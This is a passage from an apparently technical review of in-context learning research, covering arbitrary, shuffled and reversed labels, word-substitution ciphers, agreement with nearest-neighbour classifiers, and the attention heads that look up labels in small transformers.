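Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026), in *The Alchemy of Thought*, compared language models with simple classifiers. For each query, they retrieved the most similar training texts and gave them to every method. The simple classifiers included a nearest-neighbour classifier, which takes a majority vote of the retrieved labels, and logistic regression, which fits a weighted sum of the texts' embedding features. The table shows accuracy in percent with 20 demonstrations for two of the three language models.

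| Dataset | Task | Nearest neighbours | Logistic regression | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 8B | Kappa, GPT-4o-mini and nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | News topics | 88 | 89 | 89 | 88 | 0.86 |
| News Category | News topics | 82 | 84 | 87 | 87 | 0.69 |
| AuTexTification | Machine-written text | 58 | 58 | 58 | 55 | −0.02 |
| Implicit Prompts | Offensive language | 79 | 78 | 78 | 74 | 0.28 |
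| SST-2 | Sentiment in film reviews | 73 | 73 | 92 | 92 | 0.46 |
| SemEval-2019 | Offensive posts | 48 | 61 | 73 | 65 | 0.32 |

The last column measures how often two methods give the same answer, beyond what chance would produce. If $p_o$ is the observed share of matching answers and $p_e$ the share expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. On AuTexTification, GPT-4o-mini and the nearest-neighbour classifier had the same accuracy, yet they agreed no more often than chance. Equal scores are therefore no evidence that two methods work in the same way.

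Narnoli and Surdeanu conclude that language models behave like nearest-neighbour classifiers when the demonstrations are relevant to the query, and otherwise fall back on knowledge from pretraining. They had a person judge the relevance of the demonstrations for 50 queries per dataset. With 20 demonstrations, the correlation between relevance and kappa was 0.80.

That correlation comes from only six datasets, so it would have to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Kappa also rises when both methods are accurate, because two correct answers always match. On AG News, with four equally common classes, two methods with these accuracies and unrelated errors would have a kappa of about 0.72. The observed 0.86 is clearly higher, but texts that are hard for any method could explain the difference. On SST-2, unrelated errors would give 0.39, not far below the observed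 0.46. The researchers acknowledge they have not shown that relevance is the cause, and propose comparing good and bad demonstrations on the same dataset.

Their SST-2 result helps interpret the foo/bar test, although they did not replace the class names. Voting among similar reviews gave at most 73% with 10 to 30 demonstrations, probably because similar reviews often share a subject but not an opinion. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, three InstructGPT models scored above 90% on SST-2 with "foo" and "bar", without retrieving similar reviews. Copying labels from generally similar texts can't explain such scores. The models might have compared the texts by sentiment, but a model that does this has already recognised the relevant distinction, so its success belongs to the third route.

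### A task in which copying gives the wrong answer

In most classification tasks, copying an example and applying a rule give the same label. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, built a task where they give different answers. The prompt defines made-up word endings: "-il" for small, "-or" for big, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. It then shows three of the four combinations, including "big one zud = zud-or-um", and asks for the fourth, "big many wug". Applying the definitions gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the ending from the closest example gives "wug-or-um". The endings change from prompt to prompt, so a model cannot have learned them in pretraining.

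Of 17 models, six gave the copied answer at least 70% of the probability shared by the two candidates. Eight gave it 30% or less, and three were in between. Size did not explain the difference, since Pythia-12B copied while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B followed the definitions. OLMo-2-7B was tested at different points in pretraining. Between 336 and 630 billion tokens, the word "many" in the question began to influence the answer more than the closest example did. Accuracy rose above chance only at about 1.5 trillion tokens.

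The task is not classification, and its prompt states the rule, which a foo/bar prompt does not. The results still show that models differ greatly in how much they copy when copying is wrong. Two families of models may therefore reach the same arbitrary-label score in different ways.

### Tests with an unfamiliar distinction

If a model might already know the classes, it can be tested on classes it cannot know. Kossen and colleagues did this by having models classify private messages by author, using messages that two of them had sent each other on Slack, a workplace chat service. They took the last 151 messages, removed 42 that were mostly links, meeting notes and the like, and cut the rest to at most 200 characters. That left 58 messages by one author and 51 by the other, so always choosing the more frequent author would be right 53% of the time.

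All the models except one small Falcon model did better than guessing, and the LLaMA-2 models improved with size and with the number of demonstrations. Since the messages were private, the models could not have memorised them or learned from pretraining how these two people write to each other. So in-context learning can do more than retrieve a complete task, labels included, from pretraining.

The result doesn't rule out recognition in a broader sense. The researchers grant that a model may have a general notion of identifying authors. It has also learned many ways in which writers differ, such as formality, punctuation and message length, and may only have to identify which of them separates these two. In the six messages that the researchers published, the subject matter differs too. One author proposes meeting times and asks when someone will be back, while the other writes about travel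 and a holiday. A model could use such differences, or copy the label of a message on the same subject, without learning anything about style. The 500 repetitions drew on the same 109 messages, so they cannot show whether the result would hold for other pairs of writers.

In one test, Wei and colleagues used lists of numbers instead of text. The largest Codex model beat guessing by 19 points when each list had 16 numbers, and it could still do the task to some degree with 64. Models can therefore succeed with arbitrary labels even when the inputs don't belong to any familiar category of text.

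Yet even this task has a familiar shortcut. To create each task, a program drew random weights and a random reference list, and set the threshold at the weighted sum of that list. It appears to have drawn the weights from the same range as the numbers in the lists, so all of them are positive. Lists of large numbers then tend to fall above the threshold, whatever the exact weights are. For weights spread evenly between zero and a maximum, the correlation between the weighted sum and the plain sum is

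$$\rho = \frac{E[a]}{\sqrt{E[a^2]}} = \frac{1/2}{\sqrt{1/3}} \approx 0.87$$

where $a$ is a single weight. If both sums are roughly normally distributed, a rule that uses the plain sum with a suitable cut-off agrees with the true rule in a share

$$1 - \frac{\arccos \rho}{\pi} \approx 83\%$$

of cases. The largest Codex model scored about 69%. It could have reached that by noticing that the lists with one label contained larger numbers, without learning any of the 16 weights. It could also have copied the label of a similar list.

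### Disguising the texts

Another way to block recognition is to keep a real task but make its texts hard to read, as Wei and colleagues did when they replaced words in the texts. Small models' accuracy generally fell to chance once a quarter to a half of the words had changed, and large models' once three quarters or more had. But these drops don't show whether a model can learn to read the altered texts.

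Fang and colleagues compare two ways of replacing words to test whether a model learns from the prompt. Their reversible cipher replaces part of the vocabulary consistently, so every "love" might become "today". Their irreversible version replaces the same words but draws a new random substitute at each occurrence. Both versions leave the same words intact and do similar damage to the sentences, but only the first has a pattern that a model could learn. The difference in accuracy is meant to measure that learning. Unlike label obfuscation, this test alters the texts and keeps the original labels.

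The researchers swapped only words of similar frequency, because models tend to handle common words better than rare ones. They also favoured demonstrations containing the query's replaced words, so that the model could learn what those words stood for. The table shows results with 20 demonstrations. SST-2 and Amazon are sentiment tasks, HellaSwag asks for the best of four continuations of a text, and WinoGrande asks which of two nouns a pronoun refers to.

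| Dataset | Vocabulary replaced | Llama 3.1 8B, irreversible | Llama 3.1 8B, reversible | Difference across four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 50% | 58.3 | 63.1 | +3.7 to +5.0 |
| Amazon | 60% | 64.7 | 72.3 | +3.0 to +7.6 |
| HellaSwag | 30% | 29.7 | 31.9 | −0.5 to +9.5 |
| WinoGrande | 10% | 53.7 | 55.5 | −0.3 to +1.8 |

The models did better with the reversible cipher in nearly every case. For Llama 3.1 8B on the Amazon reviews, the advantage grew from 4.7 points with 5 demonstrations to 10.1 with 50. The advantage was about the same size in the 70-billion-parameter Llama and in an instruction-tuned version of the 8B model. Because the substitutions were random, this is good evidence that the models learned something from the prompt that they could not have learned in pretraining.

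The models may have learned links between words and labels rather than the cipher. If "today" consistently replaces "love", it will appear mostly in positive reviews, and a model can link "today" with "positive" without working out that it stands for "love". The chosen demonstrations share replaced words with the query, which makes both these links and copying easier to use. Most of these shared words disappear in the irreversible version. Links between words and labels should help most with sentiment, and the advantage was more consistent there than on the other two tasks. Qwen2.5's 9.5-point gain on HellaSwag is harder to explain this way, because no single word indicates which of four continuations is right.

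Fang and colleagues also looked for signs of deciphering inside Llama. They examined which words its intermediate layers predicted just before each replaced word. As a consistent substitution recurred, the substitute came to rank above the original word, but random substitution produced no such trend. They call this evidence promising but weak. A model that had only learned that "today" recurs in certain positions might show the same change.

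The words that the cipher leaves intact still carry much information. Gemma 2 classified 80.8% of the Amazon reviews correctly under the irreversible version, which no model can decipher, even with 60% of the vocabulary randomly replaced. Replacing more words would remove this help, but above about 70% the reviews became too garbled for Llama to classify under either version. Fang and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to separate learning from retrieval perfectly, because a model can't learn from a text without using some of its existing knowledge of language.

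## What do shuffled and reversed labels add?

Shuffled and reversed labels keep the real class names but change how inputs map to them, whereas label obfuscation keeps the mapping but removes the names' meaning.

### Random labels that did little harm

Min and colleagues tested whether demonstrations need correct labels. They kept the text of each demonstration but drew its label uniformly at random from the real labels. They compared prompts with 16 randomly labelled demonstrations, 16 correctly labelled demonstrations, and no demonstrations, using 16 classification datasets and 10 sets of multiple-choice questions.

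Random labels lowered most models' scores by 0 to 5 points. The average drop was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Min and colleagues concluded that in-context learning does not require correct labels, and that a user could get most of the benefit by attaching random labels to unlabelled texts.

Their 12 models are really six language models, from 774 million to 175 billion weights, each used in two ways. The direct method is the usual comparison of label probabilities. The channel method works the other way round and picks the label that makes the query's text most probable:

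$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in C} P(x \mid y_1, x_1, \ldots, y_k, x_k, y)$$

The two largest models, including GPT-3, took only six of the 26 tests.

Other changes to the demonstrations usually lowered scores more. Replacing the texts with sentences from an unrelated collection lowered most scores by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores under the direct method by 5 to 16 points. This last test differs from label obfuscation, which removes the class names but keeps the mapping from texts to labels, because the researchers also assigned the words to the texts at random.

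Some of the losses were small because the models had little accuracy to lose. Under the direct method, three of the six models were not significantly better than guessing on many classification datasets, even with correct labels. Other losses were much larger than the average. On sentiment in financial news, random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points.

### Why later studies disagreed

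Yoo and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, repeated the experiment on 17 classification datasets, with small changes such as scoring by accuracy instead of F1. They varied the share $s$ of demonstrations with a correct label and fitted a straight line:

$$\text{accuracy} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s$$

The slope $\beta_1$ measures how much accuracy depends on correct labels. In Yoo and colleagues' set-up it averaged 0.309, so going from all correct to all wrong labels would lower accuracy by about 31 points. On individual datasets it ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815 for hate speech, and they argue that averaging over datasets had hidden this variation. They also found that slopes below 0.1 came from tasks the models could barely do, so a slope near zero often means that the model can't do the task rather than that it ignores the labels.

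Part of the slope could come from label frequencies. If most demonstrations from a hate speech dataset are labeled "not hate", corrupting the labels also makes "hate" more common in the prompt. Yoo and colleagues therefore repeated the test on imbalanced datasets, but with equal numbers of each label in the prompt. The slope remained substantial, at 0.189 for GPT-NeoX and 0.308 for GPT-J.

They also proposed a ratio that compares the loss from random labels with the whole gain from demonstrations:

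$$\frac{A_{\text{correct}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{correct}} - A_{\text{none}}}$$

Suppose a model scores 60% with no demonstrations, 72% with random labels and 75% with correct ones. Correctly labeled demonstrations add 15 points, 3 more than randomly labeled ones. The ratio is 3/15, so correct pairing accounts for a fifth of the gain and the other parts of the demonstrations account for the rest. The ratio is unstable when demonstrations barely help, because the denominator is then close to zero.

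In their tests on eight datasets, correctly paired numbers, letters or random words worked better than real class names paired at random, so correct pairing helped more than meaningful names. Pan and colleagues later found the same result in large models given many demonstrations, but mostly the opposite in small models.

Kossen and colleagues measured probabilities as well as accuracy. When a model given correct labels did better than guessing, random labels almost always lowered the average log-probability of the correct answer. For LLaMA-2-70B, the largest model in the results table, it fell on all nine tasks, including by 0.51 on film reviews and 0.80 on news topics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct label fell to about 60% and 45% of its value with correct labels.

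They give four reasons why Min and colleagues found so little:

- Accuracy and F1 can stay the same while the probabilities change.
- Prompts had 16 demonstrations, and random labels do more harm in longer prompts.
- Only one of the models, GPT-3, had more than 20 billion weights, and larger models react more.
- On some tasks the models may have been close to guessing.

The evidence that model size and task difficulty matter is good, since Pan and colleagues found a larger gap in larger models, and Yoo and colleagues found flat slopes on tasks that the models could barely do. The effect of the number of demonstrations is less clear. Min and colleagues varied it from 4 to 32 and found a gap of only 0.8 to 1.6 points, apart from one case of 4.4. But they used two fairly small models, whereas Kossen and colleagues filled the whole context window.

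The original pattern still appears in some newer models. *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) shuffled the labels of audio clips in prompts for Qwen2.5-Omni and Phi-4-Multimodal, two models that process sound, and the answers kept the required format. On two classification tasks, one with four classes and one with two, the models apparently learned the set of labels and the format from the label text and made little use of the clips paired with those labels.

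### Shuffled labels also mislead

Shuffling the labels removes the correct mapping, but it also gives the model evidence for a false conclusion, that the labels have nothing to do with the texts. A model that learned perfectly from such a prompt would guess, so the drop from shuffling does not measure the value of a correct mapping alone. Kossen and colleagues mention that a capable model might notice that the answers are random and imitate this. In their experiments, predictions became less certain as the number of randomly labelled demonstrations grew.

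Suppose a model scores 80% with no demonstrations, 84% with correctly labeled ones and 70% when the labels are shuffled. Shuffling lowers accuracy by 14 points, but the correct demonstrations had added only 4. The other 10 points were lost because the random labels made the model less accurate than it was with no demonstrations. A large drop therefore shows that the pairing of inputs and labels affects the model's predictions, but not how much of its accuracy in an ordinary prompt comes from that pairing.

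As in the retrieval experiments by Milios and colleagues, a small drop is also ambiguous because it could come from the names or from label counts.

### Why reversal is a sharper test

When the labels are reversed, the class names and the demonstrations indicate opposite answers to every query. Shuffling the labels instead means that only the names indicate a particular answer.

A small calculation shows the difference this makes. Take a task with two equally common classes. Suppose that a model follows the mapping for a share $w$ of the queries and the names for the rest. As before, $a$ is the accuracy of the names alone and $m$ that of the mapping alone. The expected accuracies are

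$$A_{\text{shuffled}} = (1-w)a + \frac{w}{2}$$

$$A_{\text{reversed}} = (1-w)a + w(1-m)$$

If $a$ and $m$ are both 90% and $w$ is 25%, ordinary accuracy is 90%, shuffled accuracy is 80% and reversed accuracy is 70%. When the two sources are equally accurate, reversing the labels lowers the score twice as much as shuffling them, so you can learn more from the same number of queries by reversing.

Reversal also lets a researcher sort individual answers. In a two-class task, an answer that matches the original key agrees with the class names, and any other valid answer agrees with the demonstrations. But if a model gets 10% of queries wrong in an ordinary prompt, some answers that seem to follow the reversed labels are probably just errors.

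### Large models changed their answers

Wei and colleagues reversed a growing share of the labels, up to 100%, in six two-class datasets, with 16 demonstrations per class. Reversing 50% made the labels equivalent to random ones. They scored answers against the original labels, so a score below 50% counts as the examples overriding the meaning of the class names.

The accuracy of text-davinci-002, the largest InstructGPT model in the study, fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with fully reversed ones. If it had exchanged every answer, it would have scored 9.7%. Putting 90.3% for both $a$ and $m$ in the formula above gives

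$$w = \frac{0.903 - 0.225}{2 \times 0.903 - 1} \approx 0.84$$

so the model behaved roughly as if it followed the demonstrations for 84% of the queries and the names for 16%. With 600 queries in all, the standard error is about two points, which is far too small to explain a score of 22.5%.

Small models hardly changed their answers. Their accuracy stayed fairly flat and often did not fall below 50%, even when every label was reversed. The GPT-3 models, including the one with 175 billion weights, fell to about chance at most. For those models the demonstrations could cancel the influence of the names but not replace it. (An average near 50% can also hide datasets on which the model follows the names and others on which it follows the demonstrations.)

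Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override the meaning of names emerges as models get larger. They found this notable because larger models presumably have stronger prior knowledge to overcome. Instruction tuning weakened this ability. PaLM's accuracy went as low as 31% under full reversal, but Flan-PaLM, its instruction-tuned version, never fell below chance at any size. This is a clearer sign that Flan-PaLM relies on names than the arbitrary-label test gave, since it had done better than PaLM with "foo" and "bar".

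### Changed answers, but less certainty

Kossen and colleagues disagree with Wei and colleagues about both large and small models. They tested reversed labels with every number of demonstrations that fits in the context window. They also scored answers against the reversed labels, so a high score means that the model followed the demonstrations. On their scale, text-davinci-002's score of 22.5% would be 77.5%.

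Models in their tests learned the reversed labels well enough to beat guessing, and some of them were small by Wei and colleagues' standards. But the models remained less certain than with ordinary labels. Kossen and colleagues measured this with entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{y \in C} p(y) \log p(y)$$

Entropy is zero when one label gets all the probability and highest when all labels are equally likely. On hate speech, LLaMA-2-70B's entropy was 0.26 higher with reversed labels than with ordinary ones. With two labels, for example, lowering the probability of one from 95% to 83% would raise entropy by about that much. On AG News, a dataset of news topics, the increase was 1.00, out of a maximum of about 1.39 for four classes.

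The gap had stopped shrinking by the end of the longest prompts. Kossen and colleagues therefore rejected the hypothesis that in-context learning can fully overcome preferences from pretraining. Telling the model that the labels were reversed helped at first, but eventually brought no further improvement.

The two studies conflict less than their wording suggests. Wei and colleagues count an override when the most probable label changes, while Kossen and colleagues also require the model to become as certain as it was with ordinary labels. A model that assigns the reversed label a probability of 83% meets the first criterion but not the second. The evidence for a permanent limit is weaker, because it is extrapolated from a plateau in models whose context windows were already full.

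The models learned the arbitrary labels "A" and "B" more slowly than the real names but faster than reversed names. "A" has no connection to sentiment, while a reversed "positive" suggests the wrong answer. The difference between the learning curves for arbitrary and reversed labels shows how much the conflict itself slows learning, which obfuscation alone can't measure.

The order of the labels also affects which rule the models follow. In another experiment, Kossen and colleagues switched from correct to reversed labels halfway through the prompt, or from reversed to correct. After equal numbers of correct and reversed labels, the models' predictions leaned towards the more recent rule. A prompt with half its labels reversed can therefore give different results depending on where those labels are.

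### An override rate that can only be zero

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, a 2025 paper by Krishna Kumar, tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion weights on eight datasets, using prompts with 1, 2, 4 or 8 demonstrations in total. Its main result is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero in every condition, and it concludes that models of this size cannot learn reversed labels from a few demonstrations.

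The rate is the share of answers that equal both the true label and its reversed counterpart. Let $f(x)$ be the model's answer, $y^*$ the true label and $\phi(y^*)$ the label that replaces it in the demonstrations. Then

$$f(x) = y^* \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = \phi(y^*) \ \Rightarrow \ y^* = \phi(y^*)$$

$$\phi(y) \neq y \ \text{ for every } y \ \Rightarrow \ \text{override rate} = 0$$

The override rate is zero by definition because no answer can be both "positive" and "negative". A model would score zero whether it followed the reversed labels perfectly or ignored them completely, so we can't learn anything about the models from this result.

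The paper's "prompt alignment" is the share of answers that match the reversed labels, which is what an override rate should measure. On SST-2, it was 52.6% for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with eight demonstrations. The table gives this share for all eight models, calculated as 100% minus accuracy. The error rate with correct labels shows roughly how many answers would match the reversed labels through mistakes alone.

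| Model | Errors with 8 correct demonstrations | Followed reversed labels, 1 demonstration | Followed reversed labels, 8 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, plain | 8.1% | 21.5% | 62.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 7.5% | 13.4% | 52.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, instruction-tuned | 9.3% | 23.9% | 44.2% |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 8.2% | 12.7% | 39.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.0% | 7.7% | 47.9% |
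| Gemma 3 1B, instruction-tuned | 15.8% | 16.0% | 33.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B, instruction-tuned | 9.3% | 13.0% | 18.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B, instruction-tuned | 6.9% | 9.9% | 37.0% |

Every model matched the reversed labels more often with eight demonstrations than with one. With eight, the plain Llama model matched them on most queries, so by the standard of Wei and colleagues it had begun to override the class names. The instruction-tuned version matched them less often, which fits the comparison between PaLM and Flan-PaLM. Size alone doesn't explain the results, since Gemma 3 4B's answers shifted less toward the reversed labels than the 1B version's did.

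The experiment was also a hard test for the demonstrations because each prompt began with an instruction to classify the sentiment as "POS" or "NEG", so they contradicted the instruction as well as the label names. Wei and colleagues instead used plain "Input" and "Output" markers and 32 demonstrations. Krishna Kumar's results were still changing at eight demonstrations, so they don't show where the changes would have levelled off.

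A low score with reversed labels may reflect poor performance on the task rather than the influence of the demonstrations. On ETHOS, the hate speech dataset, the plain Llama model scored 34.6% with reversed labels, but it had scored only 40.5% with no demonstrations. On SST-2, its score fell from 90.5% with no demonstrations to 37.4% with reversed labels, a drop that is much easier to attribute to the demonstrations.

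In a two-class test with reversed labels, every wrong answer matches the demonstrations, so a confused model can look as if it is following them. Using more classes makes it possible to tell the two apart. On AG News, Krishna Kumar replaced each topic's name with the next one in a fixed cycle of four. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B gave the original label for 43.9% of the queries, the demonstrated label for 20.8%, and neither for the remaining 35.3%. If its errors had been spread evenly over the three wrong topics, each would have received 18.7%, which is close to the share that matched the demonstrations. The changed labels clearly disrupted the model's answers, but there is little sign that it had learned the new rule.

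### Longer prompts and newer models

Later papers disagree about what happens with hundreds of demonstrations. Liu cites Agarwal and colleagues' 2024 study as evidence that many-shot prompts can overcome biases. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* cites the same study as evidence that label meaning is hard to override in smaller models, even with hundreds of demonstrations. The study's abstract supports Liu's reading, since it reports that many-shot learning can override biases from pretraining. Its experiment with replaced sentiment labels used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a very large model, so it is weak evidence for a claim about small ones.

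Models other than transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can also follow reversed labels. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) included state-space models, which compress earlier text into a running summary, and hybrids of the two types. With a reversed answer key, all the models learned reversed labels on tasks that depend on understanding a given text. Two of them, Mamba2-1.3B and Zamba2-1.2B, had gained nothing or lost accuracy from ordinary demonstrations. Their improvement may be partly due to the reversed key, because a model that relies on the labels' usual meaning starts with a low score and has more room to gain.

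No reversed-label results appear to have been published for the frontier models of 2026. In the closest recent test on text, Mishra and colleagues swapped one pair of labels in retrieved demonstrations, such as "protest" and "rally" in news reports about protests, and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. The swap shifted the models' predictions towards the exchanged labels, so the demonstrations influenced the answers through their labels and not only through their texts.

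A related conflict arises when a model answers questions about images. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses pictures edited to contradict what a model would expect, such as a peacock with three legs. A model asked how many legs are visible may answer "two" because peacocks normally have two. The demonstrations showed other animals, some equally unusual, with correct answers.

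With 16 demonstrations, the accuracy of Qwen3-VL 235B rose by 27.2 points on the altered images, compared with 2.9 points on normal ones. The 32-billion-parameter version gained 15.1 points on the altered images and lost 1.6 on normal ones. Smaller versions gained less, and shuffled labels hardly affected them, much as in the early text experiments. Since the gains were concentrated on the altered images, the demonstrations must have done more than teach the answer format.

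In this test, "two" and "three" keep their meanings and the correct answer is visible in the image, so it is not a reversed-label test. The demonstrations only have to direct the model to evidence it can already use. They helped less when that evidence was hard to read. On plain images with 8 to 16 shapes to count, where no expectation interfered, their effect varied from one count to the next and was sometimes negative. The study shows that demonstrations can overcome an expectation in a 2026 model, but it doesn't test whether they can make the model use a familiar word with the opposite meaning.

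### Winning a conflict is different from being used

Reversed labels show which source wins when the names and demonstrations disagree. In an ordinary prompt they agree, and a model can use both. Suppose that the names add $u$ to the margin of the correct label and the demonstrations add $v$. If the contributions simply add up, the margins are

$$M_{\text{original}} = u + v \qquad M_{\text{reversed}} = u - v$$

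where the margin is always that of the true label. With $u = 3$ and $v = 2$, the reversed margin is 1, and the model gives the same answer as before. It seems to ignore the demonstrations, although they supplied two fifths of the original margin. With $u = 2$ and $v = 3$, the reversed margin is −1, and the model now seems to ignore the names. A modest difference between two models can thus look like a complete change in how they work.

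Measuring margins would give more information than counting how often the model follows the names or the demonstrations. Adding the two equations gives $2u$, and subtracting them gives $2v$. A researcher could then compare $v$ with the margin under arbitrary labels, where only the demonstrations contribute. If the two estimates differed, the simple sum would be wrong. They could well differ, because when the names and demonstrations conflict, the model may give the names less weight than it would in an ordinary prompt, or may discount the demonstrations as mistakes.

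Full reversal also differs from most disagreements between a name and a category in practice. Under the CAMEO rule that supportive rallies are not protests, most examples in the prompt would fit the usual meaning of "protest", and only a few would show the exception. A model that swaps "positive" and "negative" after 32 consistent examples might still miss that exception, because most of the examples it sees would fit the usual meaning. Another model might resist full reversal but accept a narrow exception. To test this, a researcher would have to reverse only the labels of supportive rallies and score those texts separately.

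## What happens inside the model when labels are arbitrary?

Prompt experiments can show that a model uses demonstrations with arbitrary labels, but not how. To find out, researchers change the numbers inside a model while it processes a prompt. In the most detailed study of this kind, Gao and Gao traced how three small models get from demonstrations labelled "foo" and "bar" to an answer. They also measured how much of the margin follows the demonstrations and how much follows word meaning when the labels are real class names.

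### Attention heads, the residual stream and patching

A transformer processes a prompt in a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. Yang and colleagues write the residual stream at token $i$ after layer $l$ as

$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + \sum_k a_{i,k}^l + m_i^l$$

Here $a_{i,k}^l$ is the output of the layer's $k$-th attention head, and $m_i^l$ is the output of its MLP, a small network that works on one token at a time. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final token into a probability for every possible next token.

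Attention heads move information between tokens. A head compares a vector at the current token with a "key" at each token up to that point, and gives more weight to tokens whose keys match better. The information it copies to the current token is the weighted sum of the "values" at those tokens.

In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, copies some internal numbers from one run into the other, and measures how far the answer moves. If copying one head's output moves the answer almost as far as changing the prompt did, that output carries most of the relevant information. (Liu used this method on label fixation in Pythia-1B, and patching three layers restored 98% of the probability that the correct label had lost.)

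Gao and Gao measure effects on the margin in nats, the unit of the natural logarithm. A margin of 2 nats means the correct label is about seven times as probable as its rival.

### How the models look up a label

The three models were Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, all without instruction tuning. The main prompts had two classes and twelve demonstrations, with labels such as "foo" and "bar" or "quil" and "zorp". In some prompts the task was to classify ordinary sentences, for example by topic or sentiment, and in others it was to classify nonsense words by their endings. The figures below are for Qwen unless another model is named.

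By the time the model reaches the query, the residual stream at each label token encodes both which label it is and the class of the text before it. Two experiments by Gao and Gao separate these. When they swapped "foo" and "bar" throughout a prompt, the margin moved by 7.18 nats, and patching only the attention values at the label tokens in layers 21 to 29 of 36 reproduced 86% of that change. When they instead replaced one demonstration's text with text from the other class and kept its label, the margin fell by 2.87 nats on prompts with six demonstrations. Patching the attention keys at the label tokens in the same layers reproduced 2.35 nats of that fall.

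A control experiment replaced a demonstration's text with another of the same class and length. This changed the margin by 0.08 nats, which is indistinguishable from zero. The result is good evidence that the models were not simply copying labels from similarly worded texts. But the demonstrations were not chosen for their similarity to the query, so copying could still matter when a retriever selects similar ones.

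About twenty heads in layers 10 to 23 add the class to the label token. None accounts for more than 5% of the effect, and ablating six of them did no more damage than ablating six random heads from the same layers. The evidence therefore supports the view that these heads add the class as a group, but not that any one of them is essential.

An earlier study, *Unveiling In-Context Learning* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2024), tested whether the word "capital" could be read from the residual stream at the label in prompts that pair countries with capitals. It could when the labels were "Paris" and "Berlin", but not when they were replaced with "bar" and "foo". This does not establish that arbitrary labels erase class information, because pairing France with "bar" and Germany with "foo" also removes the rule about capitals. Gao and Gao's prompts kept a consistent mapping, and the class was still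 present at the label.

**Matching the query.** Next, the model determines the class of the query. In Qwen, much of this step happens in two heads in layers 22 and 23. Replacing the query with a text of the other class moved the margin by 1.33 nats. Patching only these two heads moved it by 0.53 nats, compared with less than 0.05 for random pairs of heads. In the other two models, this step involves more heads.

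About ninety heads in the upper layers then compare the query's class with the keys at the label tokens and copy the labels that match. Gao and Gao call these heads readers. Ablating twenty readers lowered the margin by 0.74 nats, while ablating twenty random heads from the same layers changed it by 0.02. Ablating any single reader lowered it by at most 0.09 nats. Gao and Gao attribute the large number of readers to the small output of each head. No head directly adds more than 0.2 nats to the answer, so a margin of 1.3 nats needs at least seven.

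A reader's attention weights must add up to one, even when there is nothing useful to read. Readers put their spare weight on the first token of the prompt, known as the attention sink. Suppose the prompt has $N$ labels, of which $n$ belong to the query's class. The weight on the matching labels is then

$$m = \frac{n e^{L}}{n e^{L} + (N-n) + r + e^{S}}$$

where $L$ is the head's score for a matching label relative to a non-matching one, $S$ is its score for the sink, and $r$ covers all other tokens. With constants fitted to twelve-demonstration prompts, the formula came within 0.1 of the measured weight for 127 of 140 heads. It also predicted prompts with one demonstration per class fairly well, with a median error of 0.07. With 18 demonstrations the median error rose to 0.15, and the prediction failed by the researchers' own criterion. Extra matching labels had mostly divided a fixed amount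 of attention among themselves.

The lookup depends on whether any label in the prompt has occurred twice. The model found the right label about 20% of the time with one demonstration per class, 60% to 80% with two, and 96% with six. A label that occurred only once caused no problem as long as other labels in the prompt repeated.

Sixteen heads in layers 1 to 9 detect repeated labels, and later heads combine this information into a single direction in the residual stream at the end of the prompt. The signal along this direction was about +18 when labels repeated and −21 when they did not. Ablating the sixteen heads lowered it from +18.3 to −0.3, while ablating sixteen random heads changed it by at most 0.7. Gao and Gao do not know what causes the remaining drop to −21. Adding the signal to a prompt without repeats lowered the sink's score relative to matching labels by 1.75 to 3.65 nats in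 three strong readers, while adding a random direction of the same size changed it by at most 0.2 nats.

This step varies most between models. When no label repeated, Qwen answered with a label on 10% of prompts and Llama on 67%. Adding the signal raised the margin in all three models, but ablating the repeat detectors had the expected effect on the answers only in Qwen.

Gao and Gao also trained small transformers from scratch, and the signal appeared only when training penalized relying on labels that occurred once. All four models that learned the task under this penalty developed the signal, and none of the six control models did. This suggests why a model trained on ordinary text might need the signal. Most text isn't a list of demonstrations, so copying a label would usually be a mistake.

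Reader heads favour recent labels, but about two dozen other heads suppress whichever label came last. Ablating 24 of these heads raised the average margin by 1.39 nats in Qwen and 1.90 in Llama, compared with 0.22 and 0.12 for random heads. However, it also biased the model towards the last label in the prompt.

Heads that oppose the correct answer also exist in other small models. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, tested three Pythia models with 410 million to 1.4 billion weights on prompts containing four pairs of numbers labelled "A" or "B" by a hidden rule. Removing the opposing heads raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 points in all six combinations of model and rule type, but the models were poor at the task, and one rose only from 54.6% to 61.4%. Wang also selected heads that opposed the correct label rather than the most recent label, so they may not have the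 same function as the brakes. One group that opposed correct answers on a number rule supported them when the task was to give antonyms.

To check whether they had found enough of the mechanism, Gao and Gao kept the outputs of the heads on their list and replaced those of all other heads at the end of the prompt with outputs from comparable prompts. Their first full list of 79 heads preserved about 60% of Qwen's margin. A longer list of 189 of the model's 1,152 heads gave a higher margin than the intact model, while a random set of the same size did much worse. The test didn't change head outputs at earlier tokens, so it checks how the model reads the stored labels but not how it stores them.

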